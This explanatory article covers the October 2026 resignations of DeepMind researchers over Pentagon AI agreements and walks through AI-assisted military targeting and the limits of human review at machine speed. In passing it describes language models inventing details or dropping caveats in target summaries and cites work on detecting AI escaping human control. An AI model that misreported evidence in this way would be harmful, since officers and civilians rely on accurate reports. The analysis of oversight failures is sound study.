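# The October 2026 warnings by departing Google DeepMind researchers on AI battlefield targeting and human oversight

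## The resignations and what the researchers warned of

In October 2026 two researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left Google DeepMind and publicly criticised Google's work for the US military. News coverage tied two warnings to their departures. The first was that AI can now propose battlefield targets faster than people can meaningfully check them. The second was that the agreements Google and other technology companies signed in 2026 with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War) greatly widen what the government may do with the technology. What the two researchers said differed from each other and from the headlines, which affects how much weight each warning deserves.

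Google DeepMind, based in London, is Google's main AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. The laboratory develops Gemini, the general-purpose AI models behind Google's chatbot. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, an August 2026 announcement of a leadership change by Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, put the chatbot's audience at more than 950 million people a month. That month, Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, handed over daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone who improves Gemini is therefore improving both a consumer product and a tool that the Pentagon may run on its secret networks under the 2026 agreement.

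### The basic terms

AI-assisted targeting is the use of AI to find, rank or propose people or things to attack, with a person formally approving the attack. Each proposal is called a target nomination. Software that produces nominations is a kind of decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision but leaves the act to a person. For example, a program might scan drone footage, mark a lorry as a probable missile carrier and move it up a list. An officer would then decide whether to strike it.

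An autonomous weapon has no such officer at the last step. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

The formal distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is sharp, since it depends only on whether a person makes the final decision. But an officer who has neither the time nor the information to doubt a nominated target makes that decision in name only. Much of the argument is therefore about human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, question and refuse what a system proposes before harm is done. Any part of that ability can fail while the rest remains. An officer may have full authority to refuse but no idea why the software picked a particular lorry, or may understand the software well but have only twenty seconds to decide. The warning about speed is that if nominations come quickly enough, a decision-support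 system can start to work much like an autonomous weapon, even though nobody has changed its label or rules.

### Kirsch: the complaint about governance

Both resignations go back to Monday 27 April 2026, when Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, reportedly for "any lawful government purpose". Kirsch, a senior research scientist, reacted within a day. In a public post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), he wrote that he felt ashamed to hold his job and wondered how he was supposed to work that day. He thought the deal plainly violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil", and told Business Insider that he had woken up to the worst-case version of what employees had feared.

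Kirsch stayed about five more months and resigned in early October. By then his stated objection had become more specific. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in an interview that Google's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for deploying AI safely and responsibly in military and classified settings.

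This claim is about institutions, and it could hold even if no one at Google were dishonest and no particular strike had gone wrong. Governance in this sense means having rules, and people with the power to enforce them, regardless of who is in charge. Google seems to have relied on trust instead. Liguori told Bloomberg in April, in a remark that IBTimes UK repeats, that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad". Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had left earlier after fighting the same deal, made a similar complaint in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, where one section is headed "Building a world-reshaping technology on personal trust".

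Events over the summer somewhat strengthened this argument by showing that trust in particular people depends on their staying in their roles. Staff who had relied on Hassabis in April found that he was no longer in daily management by August, and Fortune reported the departure of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, at the same time. A contractual veto or an outside review board would have remained in place after both changes.

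Written rules are not enough by themselves, however. Google's AI Principles, the published standards for its AI work, included a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technologies until the company removed it in February 2025. Kirsch's standard, taken seriously, therefore requires a check that the company cannot rewrite on its own. DeepMind staff seeking union recognition had asked for roughly this in May. According to Fortune (2026), their demands included an independent ethics oversight body, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of the pledge.

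### Liguori: complicity and the race

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer living in London, joined DeepMind in 2023. Her first project used AI to route power more efficiently through the electrical grid. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, traces her change of mind to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies Israel with cloud computing and AI tools. Biddle writes that the tools reach Israel's military and its leading arms manufacturers. Google has repeatedly denied that Nimbus is aimed at sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

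The Pentagon agreement then led Liguori to stop working the day after Google announced it. She used a mixture of sick leave and holiday for almost six months, in what Biddle calls a personal sick-out. Her last day was 20 October.

She told Biddle that she could not stay with an employer whose work would contribute to killing, or lend her skills to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". In her letter to colleagues, in which she urged them to "stay human", she raises concerns well beyond the Pentagon contract. She writes that she no longer believes the laboratory's technology will have a net positive effect on society. She grants that one can imagine a world in which AI helps to decarbonise grids (her own job), cut waste and protect ecosystems, but calls it a fantasy. She says the world is instead racing to develop general-purpose AI.

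Much of the letter's argument depends on the distinction between kinds of AI, although the passages Biddle quotes do not state it explicitly. An engineer who builds a tool for routing electricity knows roughly how people will use it, but one who improves a general-purpose model improves it for every customer, including those she would never have agreed to work for.

She most sharply criticizes agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. She writes that racing to deploy such systems in the present society and historical moment is "a terrible idea" and will be "a net evil". IBTimes UK reports that Google had already deployed Gemini agents on unclassified systems for the Pentagon's workforce of three million in March 2026.

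The letter is thin in places as an argument about society as a whole, because the quoted passages judge general-purpose AI without weighing its benefits against its harms. A colleague could share all of her horror at the military contracts and still think the same models do enough good elsewhere to justify building them. But a resignation letter doesn't have to settle that question. Liguori had to decide whether to keep contributing, and her own complicity was reason enough to stop. Complicity was still her theme in November, when Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) presented her interview as a call to speak up about military contracts.

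### The others who left

Kirsch and Liguori were not the only ones to leave, but nobody has published a count. EconoTimes, again relaying the BBC, reports that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. *Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest*, Israel Wullman's (2026) Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, describes several resignations from DeepMind. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported in June that a Google director had already quit over the same contracts. Without a count, it is hard to say how common the resigners' view is inside the laboratory, and headlines that treat "DeepMind researchers" as a group with one opinion may mislead.

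### Who made the warning about speed

The warning about targeting speed appears most clearly in the headline and standfirst of IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* (2026), published on 23 October. In the standfirst, "researchers" warn that rapid battlefield targeting could outpace meaningful human oversight. The article's summary for search engines attributes the same warning to the researchers who had resigned. Neither the standfirst nor the summary names a speaker. A day later, Hindustan Times covered the same events under a much vaguer headline, *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (2026).

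The standfirst is a poor match for the reasons the two named resigners gave. Kirsch's reported reason was weak governance. Biddle summarises Liguori's reasons as complicity in killing and the ease with which the technology escalates war, and her letter adds the race to deploy AI. Her remark about escalation comes closest to the standfirst, since faster targeting is one way a war might escalate, but it is a different claim. A military could check every target nomination carefully and still fight a more brutal war because it had more nominations to act on.

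Wullman reports that unnamed former and current employees worry about how much human oversight the rules require at critical moments, and about whether anyone can verify that it happens. They also consider current AI models too unsafe for military use. Their worry about oversight may be relevant to the speed of AI targeting, because a critical moment in a strike may be brief. As Wullman reports it, though, the worry would apply equally to a slow system that nobody outside could inspect.

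The warning about oversight at the moment of decision is fairly attributed to unnamed staff. Headline writers recast it as a warning about speed and credited it to the researchers who resigned. The warning may still be correct. Specialists in the law of war and in how people work with automated systems had argued for years that formal human approval can become meaningless, and evidence for or against the claim about speed has to come from their fields and from recent wars.

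The resignations themselves add little to the case on speed. A research engineer who worked on power grids has no special knowledge of how quickly an officer approves a strike, and nothing in the reported accounts places Kirsch near a military targeting cell. The two were better placed to comment on Google's internal checks, because both worked at the laboratory while it was negotiating and defending the agreement, and they heard what management told staff about it. Kirsch was in a position to know at least part of how those checks worked, which makes the claim about governance more valuable than the one about speed, even though it made a less striking headline.

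### Who made the warning about scope

The warning about the scope of the agreements is better supported by statements from DeepMind's own people, though again the coverage did not attribute it quite correctly. Liguori's complaint in April that everything was "left very broad" was about management's assurances at least as much as about the contract. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2026) in early May was more direct, saying that things they had pushed to improve might now be used for very different ends, with too little oversight, and harm people. Fortune adds that some colleagues doubted they would ever be able to see or verify such uses. Turner gave the bluntest warning by a named person, writing in an essay for the AI publication Transformer that the contract "signed away Google's ability to restrict use cases".

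Few people dispute that the permission is broad. The Pentagon announced on 1 May that eight companies, including Google, had made agreements on AI for classified networks, and EconoTimes reports that it described the intended work as supporting lawful operations. The Pentagon's position is that legality is the proper limit and that suppliers should not add others. Critics consider legality too weak a limit on its own, partly because the government is the first to decide what is lawful and partly because secrecy hides the uses from anyone who might object. The reported terms do limit domestic mass surveillance and the use of Google's models in autonomous weapons, including for target selection, by requiring appropriate human oversight and control. This connects the two warnings, because if rapid approval is only a formality, a restriction that relies on human oversight is weaker than it seems.

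### How these departures differ from those over extinction risk

Several AI researchers left their employers in the same months because they feared that advanced AI might escape human control and destroy humanity. One of them, Josh Engels, had worked on Google DeepMind's team responsible for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across the full range of mental tasks). In September he warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported. Biddle contrasts these researchers with Liguori, who stepped down over what her employer was already doing.

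The researchers who left over extinction risk fear that a system will do something its makers did not want. In the military case, the system may do exactly what its operators ask, and the harm comes from the request itself or from a person who approves a bad target nomination without examining it. Research on making models follow human intentions could therefore succeed completely without resolving Kirsch and Liguori's objections, and it might even make models more useful to people they distrust.

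Still, the critics of the contracts overlap with the people who worry about extinction. EconoTimes reported that Turner, who objected to the Pentagon agreement, puts the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. Many people worried about extinction would also share Liguori's dislike of racing to deploy agents, though for their own reasons.

### Google's reply and the fear of speaking

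Google responded that it checks its contracts with public bodies against the AI Principles and its rules on acceptable use, and that staff can raise concerns internally, according to a BBC report cited by EconoTimes. The current Principles call for human oversight, testing, safeguards, and alignment with international law and human rights. When Google revised them in 2025, it cited global competition in AI and argued that companies and governments should cooperate on national security.

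Kirsch charged that Google's review process is inadequate, and Google's reply that it has a process does not rebut him. To do that, Google would have to describe what its review of the Pentagon agreement examined, what the review could have blocked, and whether anyone reviews the uses after the contract is signed. The reported reply includes none of this. Secrecy may explain part of the omission, since Google could hardly discuss particular classified uses in public, but it could describe its reviewers' powers without revealing any secrets.

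Internal channels let employees object to a manager, but not tell anyone else. Wullman, citing the BBC, writes that many staff are afraid to discuss their worries because their contracts bar them from criticising the company in public. Some also fear for their careers. Ette Media calls the provision a gag clause and presents Liguori's interview as encouragement to fight it. The researcher who talked to Fortune in May would speak only anonymously.

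Not everyone shared this fear. Kirsch and Liguori criticised the agreement under their own names in April, while Google still employed them, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents openly signed the staff letter against classified work. But some of those who keep quiet know how Google is now handling the contract. Liguori, who was on leave from the day after it was announced, had little chance to observe this.

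## How AI helps choose a battlefield target

Other people and several pieces of software shape a proposed target before it reaches the officer who can approve a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for targeting across the US armed services, divides the process into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. The manual is older than most of the AI now in use, but it is still a good guide to where people make each judgement, because the software speeds up the steps and largely keeps their order.

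### Planned targets and targets that appear during fighting

Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to plan for, such as a radar station or a fuel depot. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up, or become urgent, too late for the current plan. The two differ only in timing. The U.S. Air Force warns its officers in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* not to equate planned targets with fixed ones, since a plan can include most mobile targets too.

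*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes through deliberate targeting. Staff spend about 24 hours developing and nominating targets and about 30 choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, with some overlap. The target list closes 36 hours before the day's missions begin. Dynamic targeting avoids this wait, but commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

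The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general rigour for planned targets and for dynamic ones, which appear during fighting, but concede that staff may know less about a dynamic target when they strike it. The greater danger is therefore haste for a dynamic target and outdated information for a planned one. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, reports that Israel's forces "bank" targets before a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. Even a carefully compiled file may be wrong about a building by the day of the strike.

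### From the sensor to a nomination

Suppose a lorry carrying a missile launcher is moving between hiding places. Intelligence staff use the commander's priorities to decide where to point drones, satellites and listening equipment. This collection step yields images, radar returns and intercepted signals, but it also leaves gaps. For example, drone footage of the lorry in a yard for ten minutes at noon will not show the families who use that yard in the evening.

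Next, an image model detects objects in each picture. It draws a box around anything that resembles an object it can recognise and adds a label, often with a confidence score. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. According to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses such models to find missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships in satellite images, and its whole staff sees the results live. A model may mistake a fuel tanker for a launcher, particularly where the landscape or picture quality differs from its training images. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that image classifiers can give wrong labels with high confidence, so the analyst still needs to check the picture when the score is high.

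Software then combines the detection with intercepted calls, earlier reports and database entries into one record with a location, an identity and a history. During this step, called fusion, analysts settle conflicts between sources. Most mistakes here are matching errors. A person or program may attach an old entry to a new sighting, or count one report twice because two agencies passed it on.

Fusion is also needed to work out a target's function, meaning what it does for the enemy. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes function from physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, and concedes that staff usually cannot observe function directly and may have to speculate. For example, an image model can find a lorry outside a warehouse, but whether the warehouse stores missiles has to be inferred from other evidence, some of which may be old.

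Someone must then propose the lorry as a target, and in US practice this happens twice. The first nomination is only for further work on the target, and staff open an electronic folder to hold the intelligence, the legal information and eventually the exact aiming points. Later, a commander's staff nominate the target again for attack within a set period.

The main checks on a target's identity come between the two nominations. In vetting, intelligence agencies give a second opinion on the file. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies. They reserve it for targets that staff could easily mistake for something else or that may have both civilian and military uses. The commander can still strike if the agencies express doubt. A board usually handles validation, checking whether the target fits the commander's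 guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own limits on when it may attack). Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

Vetting is optional, so someone has to suspect a problem before asking for it, and files that look certain are the least likely to be vetted.

### From a ranked list to a strike

Staff rank the validated nominations by priority and draw a line across the list to show roughly how many targets the available aircraft and weapons can reach. The commander or a delegate approves the list. To judge a target's value, analysts consider its importance to the enemy's wider system and its vulnerability to attack. Neither measure reflects how confident analysts are that the target file is correct, so a mistaken entry for an important kind of target can rank above a well-established entry for a minor one.

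Planners next choose a weapon for the target and an aircraft or artillery unit to deliver it. They consider how the target is built, which munitions are in stock and where nearby units are. A poor choice may leave the launcher working or destroy the house beside it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose the weapon, and would leave that choice to experienced planners. But they think software is well suited to scheduling the aircraft, which they compare to routing parcels.

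Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians. They consider the weapon's effects, the surrounding buildings and the people likely to be there, then tell the commander how high the risk is. Even if they estimate the blast precisely, they can be wrong about who is inside the buildings.

A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the commander decides. If the file is wrong, the lawyer may apply the law correctly to the wrong facts.

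The approving officer receives the results of this work and can accept, refuse, wait or ask for more information. A tidy summary is risky at this point because it may hide a doubt that an analyst recorded several steps earlier.

Once the officer approves, the order goes to the unit that will fire. The army's targeting software can send it to artillery units automatically, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see as a benefit because staff make errors when they copy information by hand. But this also removes a step at which someone else would have read the order. After approval, the lorry may also drive off, or a bus may pull up beside it.

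Finally, analysts study new images and reports to judge the damage, and their findings guide the next round of targets. An image can show that a building has collapsed but may not show whether the file identified it correctly, so a misidentification can go undetected even at this step.

### The Maven Smart System

Many of these steps now run through one program, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces and which Google left the following year after staff protests. The data company Palantir is now the main contractor. The fullest public account comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute: CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

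Maven is closer to a shared workspace than to a single AI model. It combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected it to 179 data sources by 2024. Image models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a box and compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

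In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) uses interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors to trace how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through repeated exercises. At least 21 companies took part, and users could choose among algorithms. When the weather changed, soldiers noticed that one algorithm was performing worse and worked with its developers to improve it, which shows that people who look at the images can catch this kind of fault.

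The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to official figures reported by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Poland signed a contract for it in November, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its evidence is about output, showing that more targets were struck and far fewer staff were needed. It does not report how often users of the system identify the wrong target, so the claim about rigour remains unproven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want the military to use such software more widely, but they are more cautious. They think AI tools could reduce or increase civilian harm, depending largely on how well leaders introduce them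 and ensure good human oversight.

### Image models and language models

The image models came first. Developers train each one for a narrow task, such as finding radars in satellite pictures, and can test it by comparing its labels with those of human experts. A language model is trained on a very broad range of text and code and can attempt almost any task described in words. In targeting, it summarises reports, answers typed questions about the battlefield, ranks options and drafts documents.

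Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from image models and find patterns over time. According to CSIS, language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about uploaded documents and build assistants that draw on particular data. Another tool helps staff with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a clerical task with little direct bearing on who is targeted.

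Analysts have to check the two kinds of model differently. They can check an image label by looking at the picture, but to check a summary they have to read the reports behind it, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A language model may also invent a detail or drop a caveat without any sign of the error in its fluent prose.

In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), Probasco, Toner and colleagues accept that commanders have good reason to want help combining large amounts of information quickly, but warn that they must also understand the software's limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would confine language models to narrow jobs, such as removing secret material from documents before allies receive them. Some companies, however, have begun to advertise systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it, according to Probasco, Burtell and colleagues in *Not Oracles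 of the Battlefield*.

In 2023, Palantir published a demonstration of planned features in which an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received suggested courses of action, and advanced parts of the plan in the same window. By March 2026, the company was describing how detections from an outside AI system could pass into Maven, where users could question a language-model agent about them. The agent can then repeat an image model's mistake in its written answer, and a user who reads the answer may never check the image.

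### How an outdated entry reaches the approver

The following case is invented. Three years before a war, an analyst correctly records a warehouse on the edge of a port town as a store for missile parts. A year later, the armed group that used the warehouse moves out and a charity starts storing food there, but nobody updates the record.

When the war begins, an image model labels four heavy lorries in a satellite image of the yard, and an analyst correctly confirms the label. Fusion software matches the yard's coordinates to the old entry and adds the lorries to the warehouse's record as recent activity. It also attaches an allied intelligence service's report that describes the warehouse as a missile store. The allied service copied that description from the original entry, but its report has a later date. A language model then drafts a summary for the target folder that cites three sources,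 the latest from that morning, as evidence of an active missile store.

Suppose that, given the age of the entry, there is a 50 per cent chance that the warehouse still holds missiles. The lorries and the allied report should not change that figure, because a food depot attracts lorries just as a missile store does, and the allied report only repeats what was already on file. But an officer might treat them as two independent confirmations, each four times as likely if the missiles are there as if they are not. Multiplying the even odds by four twice would then give 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

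The error affects the later steps. The commander has made missile forces the first priority, so the warehouse goes near the top of the list. Nobody asks for vetting, because nothing in the file raises doubt. The specialist who estimates civilian harm relies on the building's recorded use and expects a few guards at night. The warehouse is not on the no-strike list, because nobody who maintains the list knows about the charity. The lawyer reads that the building is a military store with few civilians near it and advises that the strike would be lawful.

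The approving officer therefore sees a recent confirmation, a high priority, a low estimate of harm, no entry on the no-strike list and a clear legal opinion, and approves the strike. Four of these findings depend on one line in a database, and the fifth depends on the same lack of knowledge about the charity.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That would be true of this strike, because the officer could have refused it. But no single person selected this warehouse from all the buildings in the town. It had been selected earlier, through an old entry, a coordinate match and a ranking rule. An officer could approve every strike in a war in this way without having chosen any of the targets. The process also supplied nearly everything the officer knew about the warehouse when deciding whether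 to veto the strike.

An officer could reread the same summary for an hour and find nothing wrong with it, so more time would not necessarily have helped. It might have helped to ask when anyone had last seen a missile there. Software could make that question easier to ask by showing the date of the oldest observation that a conclusion depends on, and by counting the separate original sources of the evidence instead of the documents.

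Human staffs have long made terrible targeting mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They also make a good case that shared software can prevent one common error. Planners now keep target lists and no-strike lists in spreadsheets and slides that stop matching, so a unit may attack a place that another headquarters has already taken off its list. A single live database would prevent most of these errors.

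A shared system would not fix the warehouse's entry, which is wrong in the master copy. In one respect it makes the problem worse, because every headquarters receives the same mistake and agreement between them no longer counts as a check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that officers may check less if they believe the system has already compared everything. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software has escaped much scrutiny because a person still formally decides, even though it can introduce errors into decisions to kill.

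### What is publicly known about Gemini

Gemini's best-documented military role is in office work. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI models to its staff, starting with Gemini. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that 1.5 million people were using the portal daily. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added at the end of August. All three models are cleared there for sensitive but unclassified data, so the portal may not handle the secret intelligence found in many target folders.

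The April 2026 agreement also allows Gemini on classified networks, but it does not establish whether Gemini has been used there. After Google signed, CSIS wrote that it was unclear which of the newly contracted companies' models, if any, would become available in Maven. Until then, Maven's language functions had run on Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon dropped Claude in 2026 after Anthropic insisted on keeping restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

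Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. Michael mentioned Gemini only as a hypothetical example of a model that had fallen behind while the Pentagon depended on it. In March he had praised Gemini for robotics, which he linked to Google's video assets.

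No public evidence shows the Pentagon using Gemini to select, rank or nominate targets, in Maven or anywhere else, but secrecy limits how reassuring that is. Michael was describing users' preferences and did not list every model in Maven. Palantir says its software can work with many models, so the Pentagon might add Gemini without visibly changing the system. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain and describes a close relationship between the military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but this does not establish what any one model does in a strike.

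AI can also be involved in targeting without selecting targets. If staff on a classified network used Gemini only to translate intercepted calls or summarise reports, its mistakes could still enter a target's file when its output was combined with other intelligence.

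## Whether people can check targets at machine speed

The officer in the warehouse example could have spent an hour on the decision and still approved the strike, because nothing in the file pointed to the mistake. For a real check, the reviewer needs time, evidence independent of the machine's output, the competence to judge that evidence, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

### What a real check needs

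How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer needs to know. A reviewer may need only seconds to confirm that a box on a satellite picture surrounds a radar. Finding out when anyone last saw missiles in a warehouse may require opening old reports, asking an ally where its information came from, or waiting for a drone to fly over. A twenty-second approval, like those journalists reported from Gaza, might be long enough to check the radar but would be too short to check the warehouse.

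Independent evidence is evidence that would probably look different if the nomination were wrong. It can be the raw picture, a new observation, or the original report behind a summary. A second AI-written summary of the same file is not independent, because it would read the same whether the nomination was right or wrong.

To be competent, a reviewer needs to understand the tool as well as the target. An analyst may know artillery well but not know that the image model performs badly in snow.

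Authority is harder to assess, because an officer can formally have it and still be discouraged from using it. If a headquarters counted strikes per day and asked officers to explain every refusal but no approval, they would keep the right to refuse, but most would use it less. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that no screen design can protect judgement if the institution punishes people for exercising it. Talbert adds that policy still requires a person in the process but often does not specify what that person must do when events move fast. The Pentagon's rule on human judgement is open to the same criticism.

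Some of the fixes Talbert proposes are small. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because approval becomes the default if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion. Before a strike, the officer should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and pause if they can't do so plainly.

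*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting when AI escapes human control, lists similar problems: reviewers move too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or work in a culture that rewards speed over verification. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes a subtler failure, in which operators keep their authority but the way the software ranks and frames information partly settles the decision beforehand. Outside experts told the BBC that they shared the worry of current and former Google staff about oversight at critical moments, according to Wang (2026) in the Chinese article *I Feel Ashamed of My Work*.

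### How many reviewers a given pace requires

The workload follows from a simple formula:

Reviewers needed = nominations per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

If a headquarters receives 60 nominations an hour and each takes 20 minutes to review, it needs 20 people who do nothing but review. The table gives the number of reviewers at work at any moment, rounded up.

| Nominations per hour | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
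|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 84 | 334 |

The last row is based on a US Army goal. In the 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps, Probasco reported that army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quoted the study's description of this as the "ultimate goal". Probasco also reported that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

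Both figures are real, but they describe different things. The cell of 20 matched an older cell's performance in exercises, and Probasco does not say that it made 1,000 decisions an hour or that anyone planned for it to. If it did have to make that many, its members would have 1,200 minutes of working time between them each hour, or 72 seconds per decision, with no time left for finding targets, talking to pilots or taking breaks. The 72 seconds is therefore an estimate of what would happen if the Army pursued both ambitions with the same cell, not a measurement of how anybody works.

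The only available wartime rate is much lower. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of about 42 an hour. Fourteen reviewers working at a time could have given each target 20 minutes, and a major headquarters can easily find 14 people. Staff could also have examined many of the targets long before the war. But the figure includes only strikes, and reviewers also have to assess the nominations they reject. The average does not establish that proper checking was impossible or that it happened.

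Averages also hide surges. Suppose 90 nominations arrive in one hour and 30 in the next. The average is still 60 an hour, but in the first hour 20 reviewers must either leave 30 nominations waiting or spend only 13 minutes and 20 seconds on each. In a war they may be reluctant to let anything wait. A headquarters that wants 20 minutes for every target therefore needs spare reviewers, who will look idle on quiet days and be obvious candidates for staff cuts.

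### What happens to the mistakes

The error rates in this example are illustrative, since no military publishes its own. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes, 50 get through. If haste or misplaced trust means they catch only a fifth, 80 get through. In the second case, officers would have reviewed every target but reduced the share of wrong ones only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent, even if they never rejected a good target.

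Better software has the serious advantage of sending reviewers fewer mistakes, provided the number of nominations doesn't grow enough to offset the lower error rate. If an improved system halves the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but staff use it to produce 3,000 nominations instead of 1,000, the number of wrong ones rises from 100 to 150. Reviewers who still catch half would let 75 through, up from 50.

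People checking targets might not still catch half of the errors if the system is consistently accurate. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study described below, found that people made more errors of misplaced trust with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong, so the rare mistakes of the best systems may be the hardest to catch.

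### Experiments on identifying an enemy

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, the first with 135 students and the second with 423 American adults online. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second apiece, some marked with a symbol for enemies and others with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot presented itself as a fallible partner that could process images, but its advice was random.

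When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time and the online adults 67.3 per cent. Because most first answers had been right, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent among the students and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance, among the online adults.

The robot's appearance mattered little. People still switched in 65.1 per cent of disagreements when the machine gave its verdict in a plain text box, so the effect does not depend on a friendly face, which military software lacks. When the robot endorsed their answer, people also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the endorsement was worthless. An officer's confidence after consulting an AI is therefore weak evidence that the target is correct.

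More encouragingly, participants who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their answer than those who had first seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back.

They also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The biggest difference is that participants could no longer see the evidence. They could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone from it, so they had only a shaky memory to weigh against the answer of a machine they considered more capable than themselves. Deferring in that position is not especially foolish. The experiments are best read as showing what happens when a reviewer has plenty of time but no independent evidence, which was also the problem at the warehouse.

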